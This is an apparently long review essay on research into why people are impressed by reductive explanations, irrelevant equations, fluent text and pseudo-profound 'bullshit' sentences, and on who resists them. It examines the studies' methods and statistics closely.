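Training improves people's judgment of explanations more in their own field than in others. For *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019), Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor recruited 580 people with graduate training in six sciences and philosophy. Väth and colleagues report that experts rated good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66, a much wider gap than in the 2016 experiment. But scientists still gave irrelevant reductive information some credit outside their own fields.

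Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, failed to reproduce the general preference for reduction in three preregistered online experiments, although they used similar and sometimes identical materials. In *The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes*, a conference abstract on the same research, Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues (2023) add that it made no difference whether the topic was politically charged or whether participants were liberal or conservative.

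FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists another failed replication, from a student project (p = 0.376). This one is less informative because the students also found no significant preference for good explanations over bad ones (p = 0.062). That preference is so strong in other studies that failing to detect it may mean the project was too small or its participants were inattentive.

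Wilson and colleagues think the effect may be weaker than researchers believed, and may be changing over time. For neuroscience, the meta-analysts estimated a decline of about 0.01 standard deviations a year, which is too small to distinguish from zero. So neuroscience's appeal to non-experts is fairly well established, but the idea that any more basic science has the same appeal is in doubt.

### An equation in the wrong abstract

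Mathematics also has high standing among people who don't use it. Kimmo Eriksson, who had moved from pure mathematics to social science, suspected that it impressed his new colleagues too easily. For *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012), he recruited 200 people online who reported having a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. They read the abstracts of two published papers and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One paper examined how islanders in the Torres Strait share food, and the other how a criminal record affects job applications.

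Eriksson took a sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times and added it to one of the two abstracts. The sentence contained an equation for a mathematical model of "sequential effects". Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for. Half the participants saw the equation in the food-sharing abstract and half in the other, so a general preference for one of the papers could not produce the result.

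On average, people rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher than the one without it, but the difference depended on their field. The intervals in the table are calculated from Eriksson's means and standard deviations.

| Field of degree | People | Average advantage of the equation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
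| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |

Eriksson concludes that the effect was absent among people with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine. The data can't support this for medicine, because the 16 people in that group are too few to rule out an effect as large as the one in the humanities. The contrast between the humanities and the mathematical fields is more convincing. Experience of reading research did not reduce the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 reports as among those who had read 10 to 100.

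He presumes that people without mathematical training can't evaluate an equation and so give it the benefit of the doubt, but he didn't test this, and graduates in different fields differ in other ways too. Someone who can't follow an equation may reasonably assume that it reflects extra work by the researchers, and in a published paper it usually does. The mistake here was to credit mathematics unrelated to the rest of the abstract, which readers could have noticed without being able to solve anything. The result is also less certain than the one for neuroscience, because it comes from a single experiment with two abstracts.

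### When the text is easy to read

The equation can't have worked by making the abstract easier to read. According to one theory, though, people mistake ease of reading for comprehension. Readers of a smooth text have no reason to stop and go back, so they conclude that they have understood it, whereas a difficult text makes them doubt themselves and think more carefully. If this is right, making a text harder to read should make people reason better.

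In 2007, Adam Alter, Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues reported a study of 40 people who took the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions tempt people to give a quick, wrong answer. Those who read the questions in a hard-to-read font did better. Collins describes later attempts to replicate this in a blog post, *The study that just won’t die*. Valerie Thompson and colleagues found no effect on accuracy in three experiments, although they suggested that there might be one among the most intelligent participants. Meyer and colleagues then ran 13 replications in different laboratories. Pooled with the original, all these experiments included 7,365 people and showed no effect, even among the most intelligent.

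This is strong evidence against using hard-to-read fonts to make people think, but weaker evidence against the theory. An awkward font makes letters harder to see without making the argument harder to follow, and readers can blame the font for the effort. The replications also measured whether people answered correctly, not whether they felt they understood.

Studies of how right an answer feels bear more directly on the theory. *Mindless Math* (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2019) cites a finding by Thompson and colleagues that people who feel surer of their first answer tend to spend less time reconsidering it. Answers that come easily also tend to feel right, though Lawson and colleagues present their own results as a limit on that link. Ease may therefore discourage checking in some circumstances, but these studies concern people's own answers, and explanations written by someone else could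 work differently.

### The feeling that ends the search

In *The seductions of clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2021) worries about people who produce this feeling on purpose. Like Ylikoski, Nguyen starts from people's need for a signal that they know enough to go ahead. In daily life they use the feeling of clarity, because it normally comes with understanding. Nguyen calls this a "thought-terminating heuristic", a rule of thumb for when to stop thinking. Anyone who can make a set of beliefs feel clearer than it is can therefore get people to stop too early. Manipulators have an advantage because they don't have to be accurate. Someone who blames a factory's closure on a secret plot, for example, can explain every detail, while an honest account will leave some unexplained.

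His two examples are conspiracy theories and the numerical systems that bureaucracies use to measure value. Both let people categorize things, explain them and pass on the explanation with little effort. A head teacher who sums up each class's year in one exam average can rank the classes in minutes, and may then stop asking what the pupils learned.

Ylikoski thinks the feeling is a useful signal as long as mistakes do little harm, whereas Nguyen considers what happens when someone else benefits from the mistakes. Whether Nguyen's worry is serious depends on how closely the feeling matches the qualities that make explanations good, such as naming a real cause or connecting facts that had seemed separate.

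People in these experiments still preferred good explanations to bad ones. In the 2016 study by Hopkins and colleagues, good explanations received an average rating of 1.76 and bad ones 0.53, a difference more than five times as large as the effect of reduction. In Penn's press release, *People Prefer Explanations That Refer to a More Fundamental Science*, Weisberg describes the preference for good explanations as the most consistent finding and reduction as a "bump" on top of it. The preferences that mislead people in the laboratory make sense as rules of thumb, because chemistry has explained a great deal of biology and longer explanations often do contain more information.

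But people were far from reliable at telling good explanations from bad ones. If we treat their ratings as the impressions in signal detection theory, the averages and spreads that Hopkins and colleagues report give a d′ of roughly 0.7. A random good explanation would then get a higher rating than a random bad one about 70 percent of the time. Bad explanations also averaged above zero, the midpoint of the scale, so a judge who accepted everything rated above zero would have accepted many of them.

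A cue can also be reliable in ordinary use and still be easy to fake. Textbook writers usually mention hormones because hormones matter to the topic, so readers who take this as a good sign will usually be right. But anyone who wants to impress those readers can easily add a sentence about testosterone. It is much harder to invent a mechanism that also yields correct answers to "what if" questions. How far readers can trust the feeling of satisfaction therefore depends on who wrote the explanation and why, as well as on the readers themselves.

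The weakest part of Nguyen's case is the claim that the feeling makes people stop looking. The research on first answers supports it for problems that people solve themselves. For explanations, the meta-analysis gives a reason for doubt. Neuroscience had a larger effect on satisfaction than on agreement, and someone who finds an explanation satisfying without believing it may well keep looking. A direct test would let readers ask for more information after each explanation. If Nguyen is right, they should ask less often when a circular explanation mentions the brain. The experiments by Weisberg, Hopkins and Eriksson couldn't test this, because participants rated each text and moved on to the next with no chance to look for more.

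## Why do people find meaningless sentences profound?

People find depth in sentences with no discernible meaning, as well as in circular explanations, which have a meaning but tell readers nothing new. Researchers call these meaningless sentences bullshit, a term they took from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. His book *On Bullshit* defines it as something a person says to impress others without caring whether it is true. Such a statement may be true by accident. It differs from a lie because a liar does care about the truth, which he has to have in mind to lead people away from it.

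This definition covers a great deal, from political speeches to exaggerated stories told over drinks. For the experiments in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) chose an extreme kind, the pseudo-profound statement, because they could be confident that it met the definition. Philosophers had mostly written about the speaker's aims, but Pennycook and colleagues wanted to know why some listeners fall for bullshit and others don't.

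### Making the sentences

The meaningless sentences came from two websites. Wisdom of Chopra takes words from the Twitter posts of Deepak Chopra, a doctor and bestselling author of books such as *Quantum Healing*, and arranges them randomly into grammatical sentences. The New Age Bullshit Generator does the same with a list of profound-sounding words that its author, Seb Pearce, compiled. A program that picks a noun, a verb, an adjective and another noun from such a list can produce "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" without anyone intending it to mean anything.

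Meaningless sentences need correct grammar to seem profound. Pennycook and colleagues contrast one of the generated sentences, "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty", with the same words in a different order, "Unparalleled transforms meaning beauty hidden abstract", which is mere nonsense. Correct grammar suggests that someone wanted to communicate something, and the vague words make it hard to tell that nobody did.

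Participants read that the researchers were interested in how people experience the profound and that the statements came from "relevant websites". The researchers asked them to think for a moment about what each statement might mean and then rate it from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound), with 2 meaning "somewhat profound" and 3 meaning "fairly profound".

### What people made of them

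In Study 1, 280 undergraduates rated how profound they found ten generated sentences. The average rating was 2.6, and each sentence averaged above 2. Only 18 percent of the students gave an average rating below 2, while 27 percent averaged above 3.

The average rating of 2.6 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Only one of the five possible answers means that a sentence isn't profound, and random answers would average 3. The instructions also encouraged participants to assume that the sentences had a meaning. More than a third of the students failed a check on whether they had read some instructions, although excluding these students made little difference to the results.

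Study 2 tested whether people respond the same way to sentences written by a person. Paid online workers rated 20 generated sentences and ten of Chopra's own posts, such as "Nature is a self-regulating ecosystem of awareness", without seeing his name. Pennycook and colleagues had picked the posts for their vagueness and say that these don't represent Chopra's work as a whole. The workers rated the posts somewhat higher than the generated sentences, but those who rated one kind highly also tended to rate the other highly. The correlation was 0.88, about as high as the precision of the two scales allows.

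Study 3 was the first to include statements for comparison with the meaningless sentences. Participants also rated ten motivational quotations, such as "A wet person does not fear the rain", and ten mundane statements, such as "Newborn babies require constant attention". Study 4 left out the mundane statements and Chopra's posts, in case they had affected how people rated the rest.

| Study | People analysed | Generated sentences | Chopra's posts | Motivational quotations | Mundane statements |
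|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 279 | 2.6 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 187 | 2.46 | 2.77 | – | – |
| 3 | 114 | 2.72 (with Chopra's posts) | – | 3.05 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 232 | 2.29 | – | 3.13 | – |

Most people could tell the quotations from the meaningless sentences to some extent. If the differences between people follow a normal curve, the averages and spreads imply that about 85 percent of participants in Study 4 gave the quotations a higher average rating than the meaningless sentences. In Study 3, where the meaningless set included Chopra's posts, the figure is about 64 percent. But many people still saw some depth in the random sentences and rated them far above the mundane statements, even though the mundane statements made sense.

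### A low threshold or a missed warning

Pennycook and colleagues proposed two mechanisms. The first is a general readiness to find things true or meaningful. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert, following Spinoza, argued that people have to believe a statement to understand it and can reject it only afterwards. In a 1993 experiment by Gilbert and colleagues, people whose mental resources were stretched came to believe information labeled as false. If acceptance comes first, readers may likewise treat a sentence as meaningful until they work out that it isn't.

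Bertram Forer demonstrated this readiness in 1949. He gave psychology students what they thought were personal sketches based on a questionnaire they had filled in, but they all received the same 13 vague statements, which he had taken from a newsstand astrology book. Every student accepted at least eight of the statements as accurate.

The second mechanism is that readers fail to notice that a statement needs checking. When two parts of a reasoning problem suggest different answers, people who notice the conflict tend to slow down and think. Pseudo-profound statements also contain conflicts. For example, "Good health imparts reality to subtle creativity" ought to make a reader wonder how health could impart reality to anything. Readers who don't notice such conflicts may mistake the vagueness for depth.

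In signal detection terms, the first mechanism is a low acceptance threshold and the second is poor discrimination. Someone with a low threshold should also give high ratings to motivational quotations, and perhaps even to the remark about babies, whereas someone who misses the warning signs should overrate only the meaningless sentences.

People's threshold for calling something profound clearly plays a part. Those who rated the meaningless sentences highly also tended to rate the quotations highly, with correlations of 0.38 in Study 3 and 0.43 in Study 4. Almost half of the participants in Study 3 gave every mundane statement the lowest rating, but 22 people found these statements at least somewhat profound on average, and they also rated the meaningless sentences higher than everyone else did. Without those 22, the correlation between ratings of mundane and meaningless sentences fell from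 0.26 to 0.19 and was no longer statistically significant. A strong tendency to find almost anything profound may therefore be limited to a minority.

To test for missed warnings, Pennycook and colleagues used reasoning problems that tempt people into a wrong answer. In Study 3, people who solved more of them rated the meaningless sentences lower but rated the quotations about the same as others did. If they had simply been more sceptical, they would have rated both lower. In Study 4, better reasoners did rate both lower, and they were better at telling the two apart only when the analysis excluded people who knew who Chopra was. Pennycook and colleagues say only that their results "modestly support" this mechanism.

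Pennycook and colleagues measured discrimination by subtracting each person's average profundity rating for the meaningless sentences from their average for the meaningful quotations. This is a rough measure, because someone who rates everything a 1 gets the same score as someone who rates everything a 5. The quotations also use plainer words and more concrete images than the generated sentences, so a reader who merely dislikes abstract language would seem discerning. Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets should match more closely. Ideally, the meaningful sentences would be as abstract and difficult as the meaningless ones.

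### When the speaker has a reputation

Participants in these studies didn't know who had written the sentences. Elsewhere, readers usually do know, and when they can't follow a text they have to decide whether the fault is the writer's or their own. They normally hold obscurity against the writer, but Sperber (2010) argues in *The Guru Effect* that readers of intellectual gurus too often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". Readers who trust the author can take obscurity as a sign that the thought is too important to put plainly.

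Sperber also thinks that the overappreciation can grow out of control as it spreads through a population. Each reader who praises an obscure book may give the next one another reason to assume that it must be deep, while readers who give up on it are less likely to review it.

*The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects* (Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) tested how much a statement's supposed source affects its credibility. More than 10,000 people in 24 countries read meaningless statements that the researchers attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual guru. The text came from the New Age Bullshit Generator, according to Scimex's *'Pseudo-profound bullsh*t' seems more credible*. On a seven-point scale, people rated a statement's credibility 0.70 points higher when it supposedly came from the scientist, and ratings favored the scientist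 in every country.

The researchers had predicted no overall difference, because they thought religious people would favour the guru and others the scientist. Religious people did favour the scientist less, by 0.21 points for each standard deviation of religiosity. But at that rate, a person would have to be more than three standard deviations above the average to trust the guru more.

Every statement was attributed to either the scientist or the guru, so the experiment can't show whether the scientist's name raised the ratings or the guru's lowered them. It also doesn't fully test the guru effect, because all the statements were obscure. To show that obscurity helps a respected speaker, researchers would also have to attribute clear statements to the scientist and find that people thought less of them. The experiment does support the role of trust in the speaker. Hoogeveen and colleagues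 note that such trust is often useful, since most people who believe that antibiotics can cure pneumonia have taken a doctor's word for it.

A famous name can also make a sentence seem less profound. In Study 2 by Pennycook and colleagues, people who knew who Chopra was rated the generated sentences 2.3 on average, while the rest rated them 2.6. Perhaps they recognised the style and were wary of it, but Studies 3 and 4 found no clear difference between the two groups.

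### Seeing patterns in noise

A reader who finds meaning in randomly chosen words has, in a sense, found a pattern in noise. *Finding meaning in the clouds* (Walker, Turpin and colleagues, 2019) suggests that people's receptivity to such statements comes partly from their ability to see patterns, which is useful most of the time. An animal that flees from wind in the grass wastes a little effort, but one that ignores a predator there may die, so evolution may have favoured seeing too many patterns over seeing too few.

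They recruited 627 people for three online experiments. In the first, participants rated how random or predetermined random sequences of ten coin flips, such as HTHHTTTTHH, seemed to them. In the second, participants rated how much of a pattern they saw in either Jackson Pollock's chaotic paintings or Victor Vasarely's geometric ones. Since one could argue that Pollock's paintings do contain patterns, the third experiment used tasks with right answers. Participants said whether each of 24 grainy pictures contained an object, and half of the pictures did. They also studied tables of fictional patients and judged whether a food additive affected how often people got a disease.

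All participants then rated the ten generated sentences and ten motivational quotations from the earlier studies. The sentences averaged 2.3 to 2.4 and the quotations 3.1 to 3.2, close to the averages in Study 4. The table shows how each task correlated with bullshit receptivity.

| Task | No real pattern | Real pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing design in coin flips | 0.35 | – |
| Seeing patterns in paintings | 0.30 | −0.23 |
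| Seeing objects in grainy pictures | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Errors about additives and disease | 0.42 | 0.27 |

The picture task is the most informative because it helps distinguish a low threshold for saying "yes" from poor discrimination. Someone with a low threshold should report more objects that aren't there and also find more of those that are. People with high receptivity reported more false objects but found no more real ones, so they were worse at telling the two kinds of picture apart. This doesn't fit well with Walker and colleagues' suggestion that a habit of making strong judgments on little evidence, which would be a low threshold, might underlie both seeing illusory patterns and receptivity.

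The additive task only partly supports their account. Receptive people made larger errors when an additive had no effect on the disease, as predicted, but also when it had one. These errors look more like trouble reading the tables, or perhaps inattention, than a particular tendency to see patterns. Performance on the Cognitive Reflection Test explained little of the link in any of the tasks, so receptive people's greater reliance on first intuitions probably doesn't fully explain it.

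These are all correlations, and something else could produce both tendencies. Walker and colleagues propose an experiment that could settle this. Earlier studies found that people see more illusory patterns after researchers make them feel they lack control. If seeing patterns causes receptivity, the same treatment should also make meaningless sentences seem more profound.

### When the reader supplies the meaning

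So far, a high rating for a generated sentence has counted as a mistake. Dalton (2016), in *Bullshit for you; transcendence for me*, objects that the researchers decided this in advance because a computer wrote the sentences. He read "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" to a friend who had studied Tibetan Buddhism for more than ten years. She found it interesting, asked who had said it, and kept thinking about it after he told her it was a computer.

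Dalton can explain what they saw in it. In Buddhism, he writes, "phenomena" are the passing thoughts and emotions that distract the mind, and contemplating wholeness can quiet them. He adds that Zen teachers use riddles such as the sound of one hand clapping because they don't make ordinary sense. He can't give a literal meaning for the sentence about hidden meaning and abstract beauty, but he can't give one for the poet Kahlil Gibran's "Beauty is eternity gazing at itself in a mirror" either. He doesn't defend every sentence, and he got nothing from one about the "quantum soup".

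Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2016) reply in *It's still bullshit* that bullshit depends on how someone produces a statement, not on what a reader makes of it. A bullshit statement can be true, false or meaningless. Pennycook and colleagues had done the study because they expected some readers to find meaning in the sentences.

They also tested what they thought Dalton's argument implied. If some of the sentences have meaning for people who think hard enough, reflective people should be less inclined to mark those sentences down. Using Study 2, they compared the five generated sentences with the highest ratings, such as "Perceptual reality transcends subtle truth", with the five lowest. Better reasoners gave lower ratings to both groups, and the link was stronger for the top five (−0.36) than for the bottom five (−0.23). This is the opposite of what Dalton's argument would imply, though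 for other measures, such as verbal intelligence, the link was nearly the same for both groups of sentences. At the least, reflective people did not favor the sentences that others found most profound.

Pennycook and colleagues add that reflective people might find a meaning in a sentence but realise they had made it up themselves, and so not credit the sentence with it. This gives Dalton's view some support, because a low rating then doesn't show that the reader found no meaning.

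The reply settles what to call the sentences, but not whether someone who gives one a 4 is wrong. Even if a sentence is bullshit because of its origin, it could still express something deep. Whether the rating is wrong depends on whether the meaning comes from the sentence or from the reader. Researchers could test this by asking people to paraphrase the sentences independently. Most would probably agree that "A wet person does not fear the rain" is about having nothing left to lose, or something close to it. Readers who don't know Buddhism seem unlikely to arrive at Dalton's version of "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". Profundity ratings can't show where the meaning comes from, since two people can give a sentence a 4 for unrelated reasons.

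Readers who read their own meaning into a meaningless sentence lose nothing if they are looking for inspiration. But if they have to decide whether the writer is right, they may judge their own idea and credit the writer with it.

### One trait or several?

All of these sentences use the language of New Age spirituality. Someone who dislikes that language might still be impressed by nonsense from another field, so receptivity to these sentences could reflect a general trait or a taste for this kind of language.

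In *Individual differences in receptivity to scientific bullshit*, Evans, Sleegers and Mlakar (2020) replaced the central words of real physical laws with random entries from a physics glossary, so that one law now concerned "the total magnetic sublimation through a stiff photon". Across three studies, 1,948 people rated how truthful these statements were and how profound New Age statements were. Evans and colleagues had expected no relationship between the two ratings, or even a negative one, but the correlation was 0.60. They cite a study by Vladimíra Čavojová and colleagues that found a correlation of about the same size between ratings of New Age sentences and of empty statements about subjects such as health, economics and politics.

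The two kinds of receptivity are strongly linked but not the same. A statistical model with two related traits fitted the answers much better than a model with one. Measurement error in both scales makes the correlation look weaker than it is. Correcting for this error raises the correlation to about 0.68, which still leaves more than half of the variation in one kind of receptivity unexplained by the other.

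The first two studies included ten real physical laws, which are a fairer comparison than motivational quotations because they are as technical as the fakes. People rated the real laws 3.01 and the fakes 2.75, a much smaller gap than that between quotations and generated sentences. Those who believed the fakes also tended to believe the real laws, with a correlation of 0.62. This suggests that much of what carries over from one subject to another is a readiness to accept whatever sounds right. Evans and colleagues separately measured the habit of agreeing with questionnaires and found it only weakly related to either kind of receptivity, so this readiness isn't just that habit. But few people can check a sentence about thermodynamics, and those who can't may have given both real and fake laws the benefit of the doubt.

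People who scored higher on a basic science test of seven true-or-false questions, such as whether the centre of the earth is very hot, rated the fake laws about as truthful as everyone else did. The two kinds of receptivity were slightly less closely linked among the higher scorers. Perhaps the questions were too easy to identify people who could recognise a fake law.

Shane Littrell developed a Corporate Bullshit Receptivity Scale in four studies with 1,018 working adults in the United States and Canada. An algorithm assembled business buzzwords into plausible but essentially meaningless sentences (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026, *New study finds link between receptivity to “corporate bullshit” and weaker leadership*). Participants rated how much "business savvy" these sentences and genuine quotes from business leaders expressed.

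Littrell calls receptivity "highly contextual" and warns researchers against using one scale for every purpose. He imagines a businessperson who thinks talk of "vibrational energies" is stupid but falls for a "customer differentiated value proposition" at work the next day. Evans and colleagues' results suggest that such people are less common than one might think, since those who resist one kind of nonsense tend to resist the other, but a correlation of 0.60 still allows for many exceptions. A researcher who tested people only with New Age sentences would miss many who are impressed by jargon from physics or their own office.

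## Who is most easily taken in, and can judges be chosen by it?

Most research on who is easily impressed has used New Age sentences. Sepúlveda‐Páez, Leiva‐Bianchi and colleagues reviewed 451 articles and combined the results of 46 experiments in 12 meta-analyses (*Relationship Between Bullshit, Cognitive Skills, and Belief Systems*, 2025). The experiments came from 26 articles and had more than 13,600 participants, most of them in Canada and the United States (Dolan, *People with lower cognitive ability more likely to fall for pseudo-profound bullshit*, 2025).

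People who were more receptive to pseudo-profound statements scored lower on tests of cognitive reflection, verbal intelligence and arithmetic. Of the three, cognitive reflection had the strongest link with receptivity. More receptive people also trusted their intuition more, were more likely to hold religious, paranormal and conspiracy beliefs, and found more depth in motivational quotations and mundane statements. The links were fairly consistent across studies but varied in strength, and the studies used slightly different versions of the receptivity scale.

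### What goes with a high score

In a problem like those on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a jacket and a scarf cost $110 together, and the jacket costs $100 more than the scarf. The scarf costs $5, but many people say $10. The first studies by Pennycook and colleagues used either this test or a similar set of problems about common errors of judgment, such as the belief that tails is "due" after a run of heads. The table shows how strongly these and other measures correlated with receptivity.

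| Measure | Study 1 (279 people) | Study 2 (187 people) | Study 4 (232 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection | −0.33 | – | – |
| Problems about errors of judgment | −0.28 | −0.34 | −0.21 |
| Verbal intelligence | −0.37 | −0.30 | – |
| Numeracy | −0.13 | −0.25 | – |
| Fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles) | – | −0.27 | – |
| Need for cognition | – | −0.13 | – |
| Faith in intuition | – | 0.30 | – |
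| Ontological confusion | 0.31 | 0.45 | – |
| Religious belief | 0.27 | 0.27 | – |
| Paranormal belief | – | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Conspiracy belief | – | – | 0.17 |
| Belief in alternative medicine | – | – | 0.24 |

Most of these links are moderate at best. In Study 1, reflection accounts for about 11 percent of the variation in receptivity, which is the square of the correlation between the two.

Ontological confusion means mixing up basic categories, such as living and lifeless things or thoughts and physical objects. Participants read statements such as "A rock lives for a long time" and said whether these could be literally true or were only metaphors. The more literally they took them, the higher they scored. Someone who believes that a rock can be alive may also more easily accept that health imparts reality to creativity. But the scales for ontological confusion and for receptivity to pseudo-profound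 statements may both also measure a general willingness to accept what one reads.

Verbal intelligence was the best predictor of receptivity in Study 1, although the test only asked people to pick the closest synonym for words such as "cloistered". People who know precisely what words mean may notice more easily when the words in a sentence don't fit together. Numeracy seems to matter less, but the Study 1 test had only three questions and was unreliable. With nine questions in Study 2, the correlation was almost twice as large.

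In Study 1, participants solved the reasoning problems before rating the sentences, which might have made some of them more critical. In Study 2 they rated the sentences first, and the correlation was no weaker, so the order of the tasks probably doesn't explain the link.

Need for cognition, which is how much people say they enjoy and engage in effortful thinking, had no clear link with receptivity. People's performance on reasoning problems predicted it better. A broader test of ability apparently predicts receptivity no better than a short one. Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Do people with higher IQ rate pseudo-profound made-up statements as less profound*, found a correlation of −0.28 between IQ and profundity ratings among 672 people.

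### Generous raters and poor discriminators

A trait may correlate with receptivity only because people with that trait rate every kind of sentence highly. In Study 4, conspiracy belief correlated at 0.17 with both ratings of meaningless sentences and ratings of motivational quotations. People who believed in conspiracies therefore tended to rate both kinds of sentence higher, but were no worse at telling them apart.

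Pennycook and colleagues calculated a difference score by subtracting people's ratings of meaningless sentences from their ratings of quotations. In Study 4, this score had almost no correlation with conspiracy belief (−0.03) or belief in alternative medicine (−0.08), but it correlated negatively with paranormal belief (−0.21). Its correlation with reasoning was 0.23 in Study 3 but only 0.10 in Study 4.

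A larger Swedish survey gives stronger evidence that reflective people are better at telling genuine sentences from meaningless ones. Erlandsson, Nilsson and colleagues (2018), in *Bullshit-sensitivity predicts prosocial behavior*, had 1,015 adults rate how "meaningful and worth considering" 14 sentences were, on a scale from 1 to 6. The seven meaningless sentences averaged 2.6 and the seven genuine ones averaged 4.3. Because difference scores have their own statistical problems, they mainly analysed the two sets of ratings separately.

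Reflective people rated the meaningless sentences lower (−0.35) but the genuine ones higher (0.16), so they weren't just rating everything lower. Older and more educated people showed the same pattern. Men and women rated the meaningless sentences almost the same.

Some participants may not have been paying attention. Someone who rushes through the survey and ticks 3 for every sentence will rate the meaningless ones higher than most people do and the genuine ones lower, and so will seem bad at telling them apart. People who took longer over the Swedish survey did rate the meaningless sentences lower and the genuine ones higher. Adjusting for time taken, using the published correlations, reduces the link between reflection and the difference score from 0.42 to about 0.33, so most of the link remains. Even this reduction may be too large, because reflective people may take longer because they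 are thinking about the sentences.

### Politics and culture

The evidence on politics is mixed. For *Misperceiving Bullshit as Profound Is Associated with Favorable Views of Cruz, Rubio*, Pfattheicher and Schindler (2016) surveyed 196 Americans online in January 2016. Conservatives were more receptive to pseudo-profound statements than liberals, and people who thought well of Ted Cruz, Marco Rubio or Donald Trump were more receptive than those who did not. Views of three Democratic candidates were not significantly linked to receptivity. Pfattheicher and Schindler describe the correlations as small to medium and stress that far from all conservatives see depth in meaningless sentences.

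They also had participants rate what they call mundane statements, to test whether conservatives see depth in everything, and found no link between these ratings and conservatism. But their example of a mundane statement is "A wet person does not fear the rain", which Pennycook and colleagues had used as a motivational quotation. The average rating of 3.16 is also typical of the quotations and far above the 1.44 that mundane statements had received in Study 3. If the scale did consist of quotations, the result still suggests that conservatives weren't just more generous with anything that sounds deep, but it can't show how they would rate a truly mundane statement.

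In the Swedish survey, where people placed themselves on a scale from left to right, political position was almost uncorrelated with receptivity (−0.01). With 1,015 people, the true correlation is unlikely to be much stronger than 0.07 in either direction. Erlandsson and colleagues cite earlier studies that linked receptivity to support for free markets, so politics may matter in some countries or for some attitudes. "Right-wing" in Sweden also doesn't mean quite the same thing as "conservative" in the United States. In any case, a person's politics would be a poor guide to how receptive they are.

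The link with reflection may also depend on culture. In *Culture as a Moderator of Epistemically Suspect Beliefs*, Majima, Walker and colleagues (2022) gave the same meaningless sentences, quotations and mundane statements to 200 Americans and 201 Japanese people in their own languages. The two groups were equally receptive, with average ratings of 2.60 and 2.58, and did about equally well on the reflection test. Reflection correlated with receptivity at −0.38 among the Americans but at −0.05 among the Japanese, a correlation that could easily be chance.

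In Japan, people who scored higher on the reflection test gave lower ratings to the mundane statements (−0.40) but not to the meaningless sentences. Translation probably isn't the whole explanation, since the Swedish survey also used translated sentences and found a link of about the usual size.

Majima and colleagues suggest that reflection tests may partly measure a tendency to go against cultural norms. They cite a finding that in highly religious countries, but not in less religious ones, reflective people are less religious than others. The study didn't test this idea, and it isn't obvious how it would apply to random New Age sentences.

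Inattentive participants may also have inflated the American correlation. Americans who found mundane statements profound also tended to find the meaningless sentences profound (0.45) and to score low on reflection (−0.36). Adjusting for ratings of mundane statements reduces the American correlation from −0.38 to about −0.26. That is still clearly different from the Japanese correlation, so inattention can explain only part of the difference between the countries.

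People who reported seeing objects in grainy pictures that contained none were also more receptive in both the United States (a correlation of 0.33) and Japan (0.25). Walker and colleagues had found the same link earlier. A grainy-picture test might therefore be more useful than a reflection test for recruiting judges in Japan, though a correlation of 0.25 is too weak to predict much about any one person.

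### Do people know how good they are?

Asking people might be an easier way to find those who aren't taken in. In two studies with 412 participants, Shane Littrell and Jonathan Fugelsang tested whether people know how well they detect meaningless sentences. Kara-Yakoubian (2023) describes the first study in *New psychology research reveals the “bullshit blind spot”*. Participants judged whether each of 20 statements was profound. Ten were real quotations and ten were random sentences generated by an algorithm. Participants then estimated how many they had got right and how well other people would do.

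The people who were worst at detecting bullshit overestimated their scores and thought they were better at it than the average person, an error Littrell calls a "bullshit blind spot". The best detectors underestimated their scores and thought they were slightly worse than average. In the second study, participants also described how they had reached their judgments. Both good and bad detectors relied on quick intuition and slower reflection, and Littrell says the blind spot appeared with either approach.

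*Overconfidence in bullshit detection linked to cognitive blind spots and narcissistic traits* (Dolan, 2025) reports two preregistered studies in Slovakia, with 596 and 433 adults. In both, verbal ability strongly predicted how well people detected nonsense. Self-esteem predicted how well they thought they had done, but not how well they did. An employer who asked applicants how good they are at spotting nonsense would therefore be selecting partly for self-esteem.

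This pattern can arise even if poor detectors are no less aware of their own ability than good ones. If everyone guesses they got 14 of the 20 statements right, someone who got 9 right overestimates by 5, and someone who got 18 right underestimates by 4. Regression to the mean adds to the effect, since some of the lowest scorers were just unlucky. Equal guesses would explain why the worst detectors overrate their rank, but not why they would rank themselves above the best.

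A study of other tasks avoids part of this problem. According to PsyPost's *Bullshit receptivity associated with poorer metacognitive accuracy and illusory feelings of success*, receptive people did as well as others on verbal analogies and on recall in the second of two experiments, but they were worse at predicting their own success and tended to overestimate their results. Low scores therefore can't explain the overestimation. This suggests that receptivity goes with poor calibration in general, at least on tasks like these.

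In the Slovak studies, people who admitted to more often using bullshit to persuade others were worse at recognising it. *You can’t bullshit a bullshitter (or can you?)* reports a similar link, which differences in cognitive ability and analytic thinking did not explain. Machiavellian people, who are more willing to manipulate others, were an exception, as they admitted to more bullshitting but were better at detecting it. In general, though, there is little reason to expect a persuasive speaker to be a good judge of persuasive arguments.

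### Who overrates their own explanations

Research on the illusion of explanatory depth is less useful for choosing judges. Rozenblit and Keil looked for predictors of the illusion by comparing devices rather than people. At most, later findings are a reason to avoid judges who care strongly about the issue, since such people tend to misjudge their own arguments.

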